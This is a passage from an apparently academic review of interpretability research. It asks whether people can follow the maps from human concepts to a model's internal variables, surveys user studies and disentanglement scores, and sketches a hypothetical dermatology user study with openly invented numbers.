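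The condition has the same form as causal abstraction, and the same weakness if any translation is acceptable. Sutter, Minder and colleagues' theorem suggests that the existence of a translation may mean little. But the permissive view is right to locate the difficulty in the translation and not in the machine's function. Marconato and colleagues would agree, and add that the user must be able to follow the translation. To follow it for the weather forecast, she needs to know one formula. The translation for the random Pythia model was an eight-layer neural network, which failed when the sentences contained new names.

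## Which transformations can people follow?

Most concept transformations fall between a change of temperature units and an eight-layer neural network in complexity, and the formal definitions don't specify at what point people can no longer follow a transformation. Experiments on people give some idea, although most tested something other than concept transformations, such as a mathematical formula, a whole model or a single variable inside a network.

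### Reading a formula

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, came closest to testing whether people can follow a bare map. They had a computer generate 1,000 formulas with up to four variables, using the four arithmetic operations, powers, square roots, sines and cosines. In an online survey, 334 people answered eight multiple-choice questions each. Half the questions were about a formula's output. For example, respondents picked the value closest to (5*x*₁ + 1)/cos(*x*₂ − 3.14) when *x*₁ is 8 and *x*₂ is 6.28 (the answer is −41). The other half were about what happens when one variable changes while the rest stay fixed, such as whether the result is ever negative.

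Respondents also rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Virgolin and colleagues multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If everyone answers correctly with a confidence of 3, the formula scores 67%, so the score is not the same as accuracy. They then fitted an equation that predicts the score from four properties of a formula:

$$\text{score} = 79.1 - 0.2\,\ell - 0.5\,n_o - 3.4\,n_{nao} - 4.5\,n_{naoc}$$

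Here $\ell$ counts every variable, constant and operation, $n_o$ counts the operations, and $n_{nao}$ counts the operations that go beyond ordinary arithmetic, such as a square root or a cosine. The last term, $n_{naoc}$, counts how often one of these non-arithmetic operations is applied directly to the result of another.

The table applies the equation to some maps. The first is one of the doctor's two candidates for the "size" variable, where *d* is the diameter of the mole. The last two, the mole's distance from the centre and the first coordinate of 1/*z*, come from the example of the mole that moved across the photograph.

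| Map | $\ell$ | $n_o$ | $n_{nao}$ | $n_{naoc}$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × *d* + 0.3 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 77.1 |
| cos(√(*d* + 1)) | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 65.3 |
| *d* × (8 − *d*) | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 77.1 |
| √(*x* × *x* + *y* × *y*) | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 72.1 |
| *x* ÷ (*x* × *x* + *y* × *y*) | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 75.3 |

The first two maps are equally long, but the nested one scores about 12 points lower. Each added constant lowers a formula's score by only 0.9 points, so the doctor's formula would need about 13 more constants to score as badly as the nested one. Length therefore seems to matter much less than nesting.

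The rest of the table is less convincing. The third map rises until the mole reaches 4 millimetres and then falls, yet it gets the same score as a straight line. The coordinate of 1/*z* scores better than the distance, even though most people can picture the distance, while the coordinate's turning point depends on the mole's height in the photograph. The equation only counts symbols, so its score doesn't depend on whether a map keeps its direction or reverses. Half the survey questions were about this kind of behaviour, but Virgolin and colleagues pooled all formulas with the same four counts, which averaged out these differences.

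The equation is also imprecise. It was fitted to 73 pooled groups of formulas and explained about half of the variation in groups it hadn't seen, with an average error of 26%. That error is larger than the gap between the straight line and the nested formula, so I would trust the order of the coefficients more than any single score.

Often the doctor has no formula to read. She has seen forty moles with their numbers and has to guess the number for the next one. Psychologists call this function learning. They usually find that people learn rising straight lines most easily, then falling ones, then relations that change direction. This gives some support, which the survey can't provide, for monotonicity as the formal condition for single concepts. But people in such experiments typically learn from clean pairs of values, while a doctor must first judge the concept from a photograph.

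### Working through a whole model

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested both abilities that "simulate" covers. They gave 1,000 people three small models each: a decision tree, a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, and a neural network. The models had at most five inputs, all meaningless numbers, and gave a yes-or-no answer. Participants first worked out each model's answer, using a worksheet for the regression and the network that took them through one multiplication at a time. Then one input changed slightly, say from −85 to −89, and they had to give the new answer. They could see their old calculations but had no blanks for new ones. Guessing would be right half the time on either question. The table shows how many of the 930 people in the analysis answered correctly.

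| Model | First answer | Answer after the change | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

People spent much less time on the second question, so they were probably anticipating the answer rather than recalculating it. Their answers to that question were not reliably better than guessing for the network.

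Even the share of correct first answers overstates how many participants could do the calculation. If everyone who couldn't do it guessed, only about 20% of participants worked out the network's answer and about 54% worked out the tree's, even though they had a worksheet and could use a calculator. Stepping through a calculation in a reasonable time is a demanding standard, even for models far smaller than any in commercial use.

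Slack and colleagues had hoped that the number of operations would predict how well people do. In one of their trees, a path five levels deep took 17 operations and a path ten levels deep took 32. Among the trees, accuracy fell as the number of operations rose, but there was no clear trend within the regressions or the networks, where the number varied less. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations. No tree or regression took that many, so the failures could have been due to the length of the calculation or to something about networks.

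Defining intermediate concepts can also save a model's reader some steps. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested this with sets of rules for recommending food or medicine to imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Some rules used a newly defined concept, and the reader had to check whether it applied to the alien before using the rule. The study tested whole models, but each definition works like a small concept transformation because it turns simple observations into the value of a named variable.

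Correct answers took about 6 seconds longer for each additional concept and about 1 second longer for each additional rule. People answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when a concept's definition was written out inside the rule than when it stood separately under its own name. Lage and colleagues expected the opposite, and they suggest that separate definitions may have made the text harder to scan. A name people have used for years would presumably slow them down less than one they have just learned.

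None of these variations had a significant effect on accuracy. But participants knew that accuracy mattered more than speed, and only 367 of the 900 people recruited remained in the analysis, mostly because the others failed the practice questions. Those who remained could already do the task, so difficulty would mainly make them slower. They were still less accurate when they had to say whether a change to one observation would alter the verdict on a recommendation, which is the same kind of question as the doctor's about the growing mole.

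### How many variables at once?

A straight line is about the easiest map to follow, but a user may have to follow several at once. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people and a linear model of New York apartment prices. One version used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and the other used eight features, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Only some participants saw the weights. Everyone saw the same apartments, all eight of their features and the same predictions, so the groups differed only in how the model was presented.

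In the first experiment, participants saw ten apartments with the model's predictions and then had to guess its prediction for others. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model did best, as expected. People who saw all eight weights could in principle have calculated the exact answer with eight multiplications and some addition, but they did worst, even worse than people who saw no weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues only made this last comparison after seeing the data, which would normally be a reason for caution, but a second experiment with 750 new people gave the same result.

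Seeing the weights also made people worse at correcting one of the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high. This effect essentially disappeared in a later experiment when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, so information overload is a likely explanation.

This is evidence against the idea that a user who can follow each variable can follow them all. Every feature in the model had a familiar name and a constant effect on the price, and none depended on another, but eight were still too many. The experiment tested predictions of the whole model's output, though, so someone asked about only one of the eight variables might have done well.

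Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested the step before any map is applied, in which the user decides which concepts are in the picture. They asked 125 people to tick the concepts, such as a bed or a lamp, that they saw in photographs of scenes. The interface calculated and displayed a score for each of four possible scenes. Participants then chose the scene they thought the model had predicted.

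| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Correct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images only | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

The last column counts the highest-scoring scene, given the boxes people ticked, as their prediction. Ramaswamy and colleagues chose images for which ticking the boxes correctly would always lead to the right scene, so every error in the rows with concepts comes from misjudging what was in the picture. More than a third of the predictions were therefore wrong before anyone had to follow a formula. Similarly, a doctor who misjudges a mole's diameter will get the machine's variable wrong, however simple the map from diameter to variable is.

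They recommend that explanations use fewer than 32 concepts, but this figure is based mostly on participants' preferences. When participants could choose their own balance between simplicity and correctness, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% preferred 64. They predicted about as well with 32 concepts as with 8, though they took more than twice as long with 32.

### Finding a network's variable in a new picture

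All of these models had inputs with definite meanings, or at least definite numbers. The variables that tools extract from a trained network have neither, so users have to learn their meanings from examples. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this for six image models in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They used sparse autoencoders to split each model's activations into thousands of variables, then picked those that mattered most for the model's classifications.

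Participants saw one variable at a time, illustrated by an artificial image that activates it strongly, nine photographs in which it is highly active, and heat maps of where it is active in them. They then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the variable to respond. Clicking on a spot with average activation scored 50, and clicking on the strongest spot scored 100. Other participants described in writing what the variable seemed to represent. This tests single machine variables without involving the rest of the model.

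A standard image classifier, a network trained on labelled photographs, had the highest median score, at 86. Four newer general-purpose models of about the same size all scored lower, and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, scored lowest, at 71. Yet people felt most confident when describing DINOv2's variables, and different people's descriptions of the same variable agreed least for this model. People's confidence that they understand a variable is evidently a poor guide to whether they do.

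The best predictor of these scores was how local a model's variables were, meaning how concentrated their activity was in a small part of the picture. How well the model classifies images did not predict the scores. Across the six models, the rank correlation between locality and the click scores was 0.91. Part of this could be an artefact, because the same kind of heat map was used to measure locality and to score the clicks. But locality also correlated with agreement between people's written descriptions (0.82), which is scored without a heat map. So it probably helps people if a variable responds to an ear or a wheel rather than to half the scene.

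Another predictor was whether the model's measure of similarity matches people's, but only for broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or more like grass. Agreement with people on fine visual differences, such as those between two species of butterfly, made no significant difference. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) reports clicks from 228 people, but a correlation across models has only six data points.

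Changing a model experimentally gives better evidence than comparing models that differ in many ways. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, used the same clicking task with 119 people to compare DINOv2, its successor DINOv3, and a version of DINOv2 trained further on human judgements of which images look alike.

| Model | Median click score | Match with human similarity judgements | Image classification accuracy |
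|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 71.2 | 86.8% | 84% |
| DINOv3 | 78.1 | 87.8% | 83.9% |
| DINOv2 with extra training | 86.8 | 95.5% | 77% |

The extra training raised the click score by almost 16 points but lowered accuracy by 7 points. The retrained model's click score was significantly higher than those of DINOv2 and DINOv3, which did not differ significantly from each other.

This result seems to conflict with the comparison of six models, because the extra training used the fine visual judgements that had made no difference there. At least two explanations could reconcile them. First, the six models all matched people's fine judgements about equally well, between 83.5% and 87.8%, so a correlation would have been hard to detect, whereas the retrained model is far outside that range. Second, the training also made the variables visibly more local, so locality may explain the result, and similarity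 to human judgement may have mattered only because it increased locality. *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?* doesn't separate the effects of locality and similarity.

The clicking task also tests only part of following a map. It shows that people can find what a variable responds to, which they need to do to name it. But they never had to predict how strongly the variable would respond, or how the response would change if the object became larger or darker. A "size" variable that is active only on moles could get an excellent click score even if its values put the moles in the wrong order of size.

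### What data preparation does to a variable

Some machine variables are hard to read because engineers transformed them before training. Engineers routinely rescale inputs, take logarithms, split categories into yes-or-no columns and combine several measurements into one. Each step has a known formula, so software can often undo it before showing the variable to anyone. Zytek and colleagues describe what experts thought of such variables in five fields, including child welfare, online teaching and heart surgery.

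One-hot encoding, which splits a category into yes-or-no columns, confused the child-welfare screeners, although it seemed harmless for small, medium and large moles. The screeners had to work out what a line such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE" meant in an explanation. For gender, the remedy was to put the category back together and show "gender: male" instead of "gender is male: TRUE". They also preferred "the child has no siblings" to "the child has siblings: FALSE". The problem is the work of translating each line back into ordinary language, not the map itself, and that work adds up with hundreds of features.

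Logarithms cause a different difficulty. Zytek and colleagues count "log(humidity)" as readable, because the words are clear, but not as understandable, because people don't normally reason about that quantity. They recommend reversing such steps, for instance by squaring a variable that stores a square root. Software could likewise turn the 1.39 that machine B stores for a mole of size level 4 back into a 4. The formula survey didn't measure how much this would help, because it included no logarithms.

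Grouping numbers can make them easier to read if the groups mean something. The screeners readily used age groups based on child development, such as infant, toddler and teenager. For forest data, Zytek and colleagues contrast ecological zones such as "foothills" with bands of equal width, which produce labels like "2525m - 3192m". The user loses some precision because she can't tell from "toddler" whether a child is about to move into the next group.

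Some experts preferred composite features, while others wanted less summarising. In online teaching, the most useful variables were broad ones such as "participation", which sums up how much a student has worked with the course materials. The surgeons' team, six clinicians with an average of 17.5 years of experience, wanted less summarising and found some averaged features harder to interpret than the original signals. A steady pulse of 70 can have the same average as one that swings between 40 and 100. Security analysts also found the original network logs more useful than features calculated from them, because they had to investigate the specific addresses a suspicious computer had contacted.

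All of this comes from experience on projects, and Zytek and colleagues give no measurements of how well the experts understood a feature before and after someone changed it. The examples are plausible, but we can't tell from them which changes matter most.

### Expertise and the experiment that is missing

These studies suggest that a map is easiest to follow when it contains no nested functions, gives its result in a familiar unit and responds to something the user can point at, and when the user has only a few such maps to deal with at a time. None of the studies measured how much more an expert could follow. Virgolin and colleagues asked respondents how familiar they were with formulas but didn't compare them by familiarity, because there were too few respondents and their levels of expertise were too unevenly distributed. The respondents were recruited partly through university departments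 and a mathematics forum, so the general public might score lower. Most participants in the other studies were paid online workers with no special knowledge of the subject.

Expertise may help less with machine variables than one might hope, as the earlier cases suggest. The clinicians and security analysts were very good at reading the data they worked with every day, which was why they wanted the original data back. An expert's advantage seems tied to particular representations. A dermatologist can probably judge a diameter better than her patient can, but she isn't obviously better at guessing what a network does with it.

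Few studies directly test whether people can follow a map from concepts to a variable. Zytek and colleagues reviewed 106 papers that mention interpretable features and found only one that measured interpretability directly in a user study. In that study, Yadav and colleagues tested whether 35 people could calculate each feature's value for new data when given its definition and formula.

*Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?* describes a 2020 study by Hebart and colleagues that is closer to the doctor's situation. The researchers had built a model that predicts which objects people consider similar, and they tested whether its variables meant anything to people. Twenty participants saw images arranged along one variable, from low values to high, and then placed new images on the same scale. From the averaged placements, the researchers could reconstruct the model's similarities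 between objects quite accurately. So people can learn a scale from examples and place new cases on it, at least on average.

But those variables came from a model of human judgement, so they were probably easier to follow than most. The new images also differed from the old ones in many ways at once, whereas the doctor wants to know how the number changes if the mole grows by a millimetre and everything else stays the same. None of the studies here tested people on that question.

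## How can one test whether a user understands a transformation?

Testing people on the doctor's question would be slow, since doctors and patients would need separate studies. Before recruiting participants, researchers can compute some scores from the model alone to find maps that break the conditions for alignment, though these scores can't show that anyone understands a map.

### Scores that need no user

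Marconato and colleagues discuss three such scores. The first is linear DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness). A researcher collects pictures with known concept values, rescales everything to run from 0 to 1, and fits a linear regression that predicts each concept from the machine's variables. A penalty pushes unnecessary weights to zero. The disentanglement part measures how concentrated each variable's weights are on a single concept. With two concepts, a variable with all its weight on diameter scores 1, an 80/20 split scores 0.28, and an even split scores 0.

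If every variable predicts only one concept, and does so accurately, then each variable has a linear relationship with its concept, and both conditions for alignment hold, the ban on mixing (D1) and monotonicity (D2). The reverse isn't true, because a curved map can be monotonic and still fit a line badly.

Accuracy is essential here because a variable that scrambles the size levels still puts all its weight on size. Its disentanglement score is therefore perfect, and only its poor predictions reveal the scrambling. Yet *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) lists the disentanglement part on its own among the three scores that researchers in this field use most. Some researchers also replace the regression with decision trees, which can memorize a scrambled table and predict size perfectly from it.

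The second score, the interventional robustness score, tests only for mixing. The researcher holds the diameter fixed, changes everything else, and records how far the "size" variable moves. If it can move by 0.5 when anything may change, but only by 0.1 when the diameter is fixed, the score is 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8. This test is close to the definition of D1, but it requires pictures in which someone has changed one thing at a time. It also gives a perfect score to a scrambled variable that follows only size.

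For D2, Marconato and colleagues suggest a rank correlation of distances. The researcher sets concept *i* to many pairs of values, $g_i$ and $g_i'$, leaves the other concepts alone, and compares

$$|g_i - g_i'|^2 \quad \text{with} \quad \big\|\mathbb{E}[M_{\mathcal{J}} \mid do(G_i \leftarrow g_i)] - \mathbb{E}[M_{\mathcal{J}} \mid do(G_i \leftarrow g_i')]\big\|^2.$$

The score is 1 if larger changes in the concept always go with larger changes in the machine's variables. A monotonic map can still score below 1. For example, if a machine stores the logarithm of the size level, going from 1 to 2 changes the variable by 0.69, while the larger step from 3 to 5 changes it by only 0.51.

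The table shows how much this matters for five maps. The last column gives a simpler alternative, the rank correlation between the size levels and the variable's own values.

| Variable at size levels 1 to 5 | Variation a straight line explains | Rank correlation of distances | Rank correlation of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0, 0.69, 1.10, 1.39, 1.61 (logarithm) | 95% | 0.86 | 1.00 |
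| 10, 11, 48, 49, 500 | 58% | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 10, 20, 30, 41, 40 | 93% | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 30, 10, 50, 20, 40 (scrambled) | 9% | −0.56 | 0.30 |

The fourth map violates D2 because it falls between levels 4 and 5, yet it scores better than the third map, which always rises, on both the straight-line fit and the distances. So no cut-off on either measure would separate the monotonic maps from the others. The rank correlation of values does separate them, since it equals 1 or −1 exactly when the averages always rise or always fall. But it only works for one variable at a time, because the points in a block of several variables have no single order. Distances can be computed without one, which may be why Marconato and colleagues chose them.

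There is also some reason to penalise the third map, since a user who knows that it rises still can't guess by how much. The distance score is best seen as a measure of how even the steps are. Evenness may be closer to what the doctor needs than D2 is, but measuring it doesn't test D2.

All of these scores use averages, which can take a lot of data to estimate precisely. Suppose again that "size" averages 0.70 for 4-millimetre moles and 0.71 for 5-millimetre moles, with a standard deviation of 0.1 between photographs. A researcher would need about 800 photographs of moles of each size for the difference to be twice its standard error.

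### Scores for concepts that go together

Marconato and colleagues had no score for blocks or causally linked concepts, and Joshi and colleagues show that the usual scores can fail badly even when concepts are merely correlated. Joshi and colleagues calculated the machine's variables directly from known factors instead of training networks, so any error came from the score itself.

One common score matches each concept with a machine variable and averages the correlations. An equal mixture of two unrelated concepts has a correlation of 0.71 with each. If the concepts have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, that figure rises to 0.97, and the mixture looks like a nearly perfect copy of either. Joshi and colleagues prove that the score for a mixed code approaches 1 as the factors become more strongly correlated. In their tests, another score, DCI, has the opposite fault and falls close to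 zero for almost any mixing.

The matching score also doesn't account for concepts that the machine has lost. It stays at 1 when the machine stores only one of ten independent factors, because it is computed only from matched pairs. With few examples, even noise can score high. In one setting with half as many variables as examples, random numbers scored 0.83. Joshi and colleagues therefore recommend also scoring a random code, to see how much a model's score exceeds that baseline.

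Their running example is an electrical circuit with four quantities: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current determine voltage. A machine that stores only temperature and current therefore loses no information, but no score they tested detects this when a missing quantity depends on two others. A user, however, needs to know Ohm's law to work out the voltage, and she won't find a variable to call "voltage".

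Two earlier papers partly addressed this problem. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020), the standard scores showed no clear trend as the correlation between two factors changed. Computing DCI for just those two factors revealed mixing that the average over all factors had hidden. *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (2020) adapts an older score to causally related factors. The adapted score requires the true causal model to generate test data, and the paper leaves a widely applicable score to future work.

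The best later candidate comes from Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*. Knowing that a fruit is banana-shaped tells you that it is probably yellow, so even a perfect shape variable carries information about colour. They therefore ask what share of a variable's information its own concept accounts for. For variable $Z_j$, concept $Y_i$ and input *X*, this share is the minimality

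$$m_{ij} = \frac{I(Z_j; Y_i)}{I(Z_j; X)}.$$

A perfect shape variable scores 1 on minimality, because everything it reveals about colour comes through shape. Another score, sufficiency, measures how much of the information about the concept the variable contains. In tests with four artificial factors, these were the only scores that reached 1 whenever each variable followed its own factor, no matter how strongly the factors depended on each other. Almudévar and Ortega also trained 36 networks on each of three image collections. On all three, minimality correlated well with the interventional robustness score, while most other scores correlated weakly or negatively.

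Minimality still doesn't replace interventions. If every large mole in a collection is dark and every small one pale, a variable that copies darkness scores perfectly as a size variable. Almudévar and Ortega accept that scores should rise as concepts become more dependent, because a variable's information can then be attributed to either concept. This is reasonable for describing a collection of pictures, but it won't help the doctor, who wants to know what happens if a pale mole grows.

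The method also becomes impractical for blocks, because it divides each variable into bins. The artificial tests used 20 bins per variable and 5,000 samples, so a block of three variables would have 8,000 combinations of bins, more than the number of samples. Both scores also measure only information, so a scrambled variable can get 1 on both.

Later work therefore introduced a score for mixing among dependent concepts. For causally linked concepts, one can also test mixing directly by forcing a block's own concepts to fixed values and changing the others, as with the coated iron. But none of these scores measures whether a person can follow the rule inside a block.

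### A study with people

In their preprint, Marconato and colleagues leave the testing of simulatability to user studies but don't design one. One possible design follows, and all its numbers are invented.

Suppose the clinic's model displays four variables, "size", "darkness", "border irregularity" and "roughness". The researchers prepare pairs of pictures that differ in one concept and run them through the model to find out how each variable changes. A participant sees the first picture with its four numbers, and then reads, for example, that the mole grows from 4 to 5 millimetres while everything else stays the same. She predicts whether each variable rises, falls or stays the same. The researchers decide beforehand how small a change must be to count as staying the same.

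The researchers randomly assign 40 dermatologists to two groups of 20. One group sees only the variables' names. The other first studies the explanation being tested, such as a formula or a set of worked examples. The test then uses new pictures, including some with diameters that weren't in any example, because someone who has memorised a table for 3, 5 and 7 millimetres may not know what happens at 6.

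Each participant answers 12 questions and makes a prediction about each of four variables in every question, for a total of 48 predictions. The variable named after the changed concept moves in every question. In six questions, one other variable also moves because the model mixes some concepts. The predictions therefore cover 12 expected movements, 6 side effects, and 30 cases in which a variable stays the same.

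The one-third score expected from random guessing among three answers is far too low a baseline. Someone who always answers "stays the same" gets 30 out of 48, or 63%. A participant can do better by trusting the variables' names, predicting that "size" rises when size rises and that nothing else moves. If two of the four variables actually fall when their concept increases, and the questions cover all four equally, this participant gets half the predicted movements right, misses every side effect and gets the rest right. They score 75% without knowing anything about the map.

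| | Trusting the names | Group with names only | Group with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable named after the changed concept (12) | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Side effects on other variables (6) | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| Variables that stay the same (30) | 100% | 92% | 88% |
| All 48 predictions | 75% | 71% | 79% |

The explanation raises scores by only 8 points overall, but by 30 points on the variable people were thinking of. They learned little from it about side effects, which they still miss 70% of the time. If the study had asked only about "size" when the size changed, the researchers would have reported 80% and never learned that participants overlook changes to other variables.

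One must also be careful about counting answers. Each group gives 240 answers about the variable named after the changed concept. If these were independent, the 30-point gain would have a margin of error of about 8 points either way. However, a doctor who has misunderstood "roughness" will probably get every question about it wrong. A standard correction for *n* answers, with *k* from each person, is

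$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho},$$

where ρ measures how alike one person's answers are. If ρ is 0.3, the 240 answers are worth only about 56 independent ones, and the margin grows to about 17 points. A gain of 30 points would survive this, but a gain of 10 would not. The researchers could also calculate one score for each person and compare the two sets of 20.

The least a user might need to know is the direction of a change. To test whether participants also know its size, the researchers could ask for the new number and compare the errors with those of someone who always repeats the old number. To test whether participants can work backwards from a value, they could show a value of 0.8 and ask which of several moles it belongs to. A participant may pass one of these tests and fail another.

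This study would directly test the map from concepts to variables, but only for the people, concepts and ranges of values it includes. We couldn't conclude much about a 15-millimetre mole from users' success with moles of 2 to 8 millimetres.

### Language models as stand-ins

Because such studies are expensive, some researchers use language models in place of participants. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) does this to compare tools that extract concepts from text classifiers. One of these classifiers guesses a person's occupation from a short biography. The language model, or simulator, reads a description of the task and a list of the concepts that matter for each occupation. In some versions it also sees 20 biographies with the classifier's answers. It then predicts the classifier's answers for 20 new biographies.

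If the classifier were nearly always right, a simulator could predict its answers just by working out the correct occupation. *ConSim* therefore selects the texts so that the classifier is wrong on half of them.

In September 2026, Poché and colleagues published a replication with more datasets, four simulators, and other types of explanation. It broadly reproduced the original ranking of the tools, with sparse autoencoders near the top. In the same study, simulators often scored above 0.7 without seeing an explanation.

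A score of 0.7 is higher than it sounds. Let *a* be the share of the classifier's correct answers that the simulator matches, and *b* the share of its errors that the simulator matches. As each kind makes up half the sample,

$$\frac{a+b}{2} = 0.7, \quad \text{so} \quad b = 1.4 - a \ge 0.4.$$

The balanced test had 20 texts, 10 that the classifier labeled correctly and 10 that it got wrong. The simulator matched the classifier on 14, so at least 4 of the matches must be errors. It therefore reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without access to any examples of the classifier's behavior. Perhaps the same misleading biographies lead both models to the wrong answer, or some of the dataset's labels are wrong and both models are right.

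This leaves explanations little room to improve the score. For three of the four simulators, concept explanations generally raised it by only one to three points, and written justifications did not reliably raise it. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, usually did worse with explanations than without.

The content of the explanations sometimes made no difference to the average score. For a set of biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one tool described a concept relevant to dentists with words such as "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth". Another gave "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as a sign that someone was not a dentist. The average score was 0.712 with both tools.

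Poché and colleagues suspect that simulators mostly solve the original task and pay little attention to the classifier. The clearest evidence comes from a test in which simulators had to predict how a classifier would label film reviews. When they were given no examples, over 90% of their answers matched the true sentiment, but only about half matched the classifier. Telling simulators to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores. Explanations helped most with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where a simulator can't rely as much on solving the task. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that none of this proves the simulators ignored the explanations.

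*ConSim* already replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that a simulator can't answer "surgeon" from general knowledge and has to learn what "Class_0" means from the examples and the explanation. To test this remedy, Poché and colleagues invented a deliberately empty explanation whose only concepts are the class names. It links "Class_0" to the concept "surgeon" but contains nothing about how the classifier recognises surgeons.

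With anonymous labels, this explanation beat every real method, by 0.022 over sparse autoencoders and by 0.138 over no explanation. With the names visible, it added only 0.002, so almost all of its benefit came from revealing the hidden names. Real explanations can also reveal names, though less obviously. For example, "scalpel" points to a surgeon, and replacing the word with a synonym wouldn't prevent that.

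Poché and colleagues recommend including this empty explanation as a baseline, testing more of the classifier's errors, and using several simulators. The names-only group in the dermatology study serves as a similar baseline. The simulators used by Poché and colleagues had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without step-by-step reasoning. Stronger models might therefore use explanations better, but they would also be better at solving the task themselves.

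A simulator could also answer the dermatologists' questions about variables, but its limits differ from a doctor's. A language model, for example, can calculate the result of a formula with a logarithm far more easily than most people can. If the simulator passes, the explanation contains enough information to predict the variable. This doesn't show that a doctor could make the same prediction in a consultation, so a researcher would have to check some of the simulator's results against real doctors.

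### Do a model's own explanations help?

A January 2026 study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested both people and language models using yes-or-no questions that need some background knowledge. Participants saw a question, GPT-4's answer, and an altered version of the question, then predicted GPT-4's answer to the altered version. For instance, GPT-4 said that you can't replace bowling pins with Dustin Hoffman's Oscars. Participants then predicted what it would say if someone modified the Oscars to have the size, shape and weight of bowling pins.

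The 28 participants, all students, made predictions first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence on a five-point scale rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Treating the roughly 700 answers in each phase as independent gives a margin of error of about 5 points on the difference, so the 2-point gain could easily be due to chance. Practice may also have helped, since everyone did the phases in the same order. The rise in confidence is much harder to dismiss, and it is worrying because accuracy barely changed.

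The results also depended on how the researchers altered the questions. When they added relevant facts, accuracy rose from 76% to 82%. When they reversed an assumption, as with the Oscars, it rose from 36% to 40%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. The participants' written comments help explain these results. Explanations were useful when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question, but they often didn't mention the condition that had changed. Sometimes a persuasive but irrelevant detail led people to abandon a correct prediction.

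Language models acting as judges appeared to gain much more, about 15 points for GPT-4.1 and about 31 for the weaker GPT-3.5. However, the models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people always had to choose. In one typical comparison, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 66.0% to 80.9%. The share of questions it answered rose from 76.8% to 91.9%, while its accuracy on those questions rose only from 86.0% to 88.1%. Answering the declined questions by coin flip would have reduced the gain from about 15 points to about 7.

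Without explanations, judges often assumed that the model would repeat its first answer. Explanations helped by making this assumption less common, especially when the first answer had been wrong. A similar assumption in the dermatology study would be that a variable never changes, which is another reason to score the different kinds of change separately.

The judges were poor substitutes for the participants. On questions that both answered, judges and participants gave the same prediction about 60% of the time, with or without explanations, compared with 50% for random guessing.

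### Right about the output, wrong about the map

*ConSim*, its replication and the January 2026 study all test predictions of a model's output. A user can predict the output correctly even when she is wrong about the variables. Suppose the clinic's "size" variable is a tenth of the diameter in millimetres plus 0.3, and the model refers patients when this variable exceeds 0.75, which means a diameter above 4.5 millimetres. A doctor who believes that the variable is a sixth of the diameter will arrive at the same cutoff, so she will predict every decision correctly, including what happens if a 4-millimetre mole grows to 5. But she will expect the variable to be 0.50 for a 3-millimetre mole, when it is 0.60, and 1.00 for a 6-millimetre mole, when it is 0.90.

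Asking her only whether the variable rises or falls wouldn't reveal her mistake either, because she correctly expects it to rise. The researchers would have to ask for the number. If she hadn't seen the referral rule, she might even get the direction wrong. She could think that "size" falls as moles grow and that low values lead to referral, and still predict every decision correctly.

Conversely, someone may understand every variable and still be unable to combine eight of them into a prediction, as in the experiment with apartment prices. A poor result on an output test therefore doesn't show that the map caused the failure.

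*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates three qualities of an explanation: faithfulness to the model's computation, plausibility to the reader, and utility for the reader's purpose. Asking users to predict the model's outputs tests utility, and it may be the right test for a doctor who only wants to know which patients the model will refer. But she needs to know the transformation if she has to decide from "size = 0.6" whether the model has measured the mole correctly.

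## Can models be built with variables that users can follow, and at what cost?

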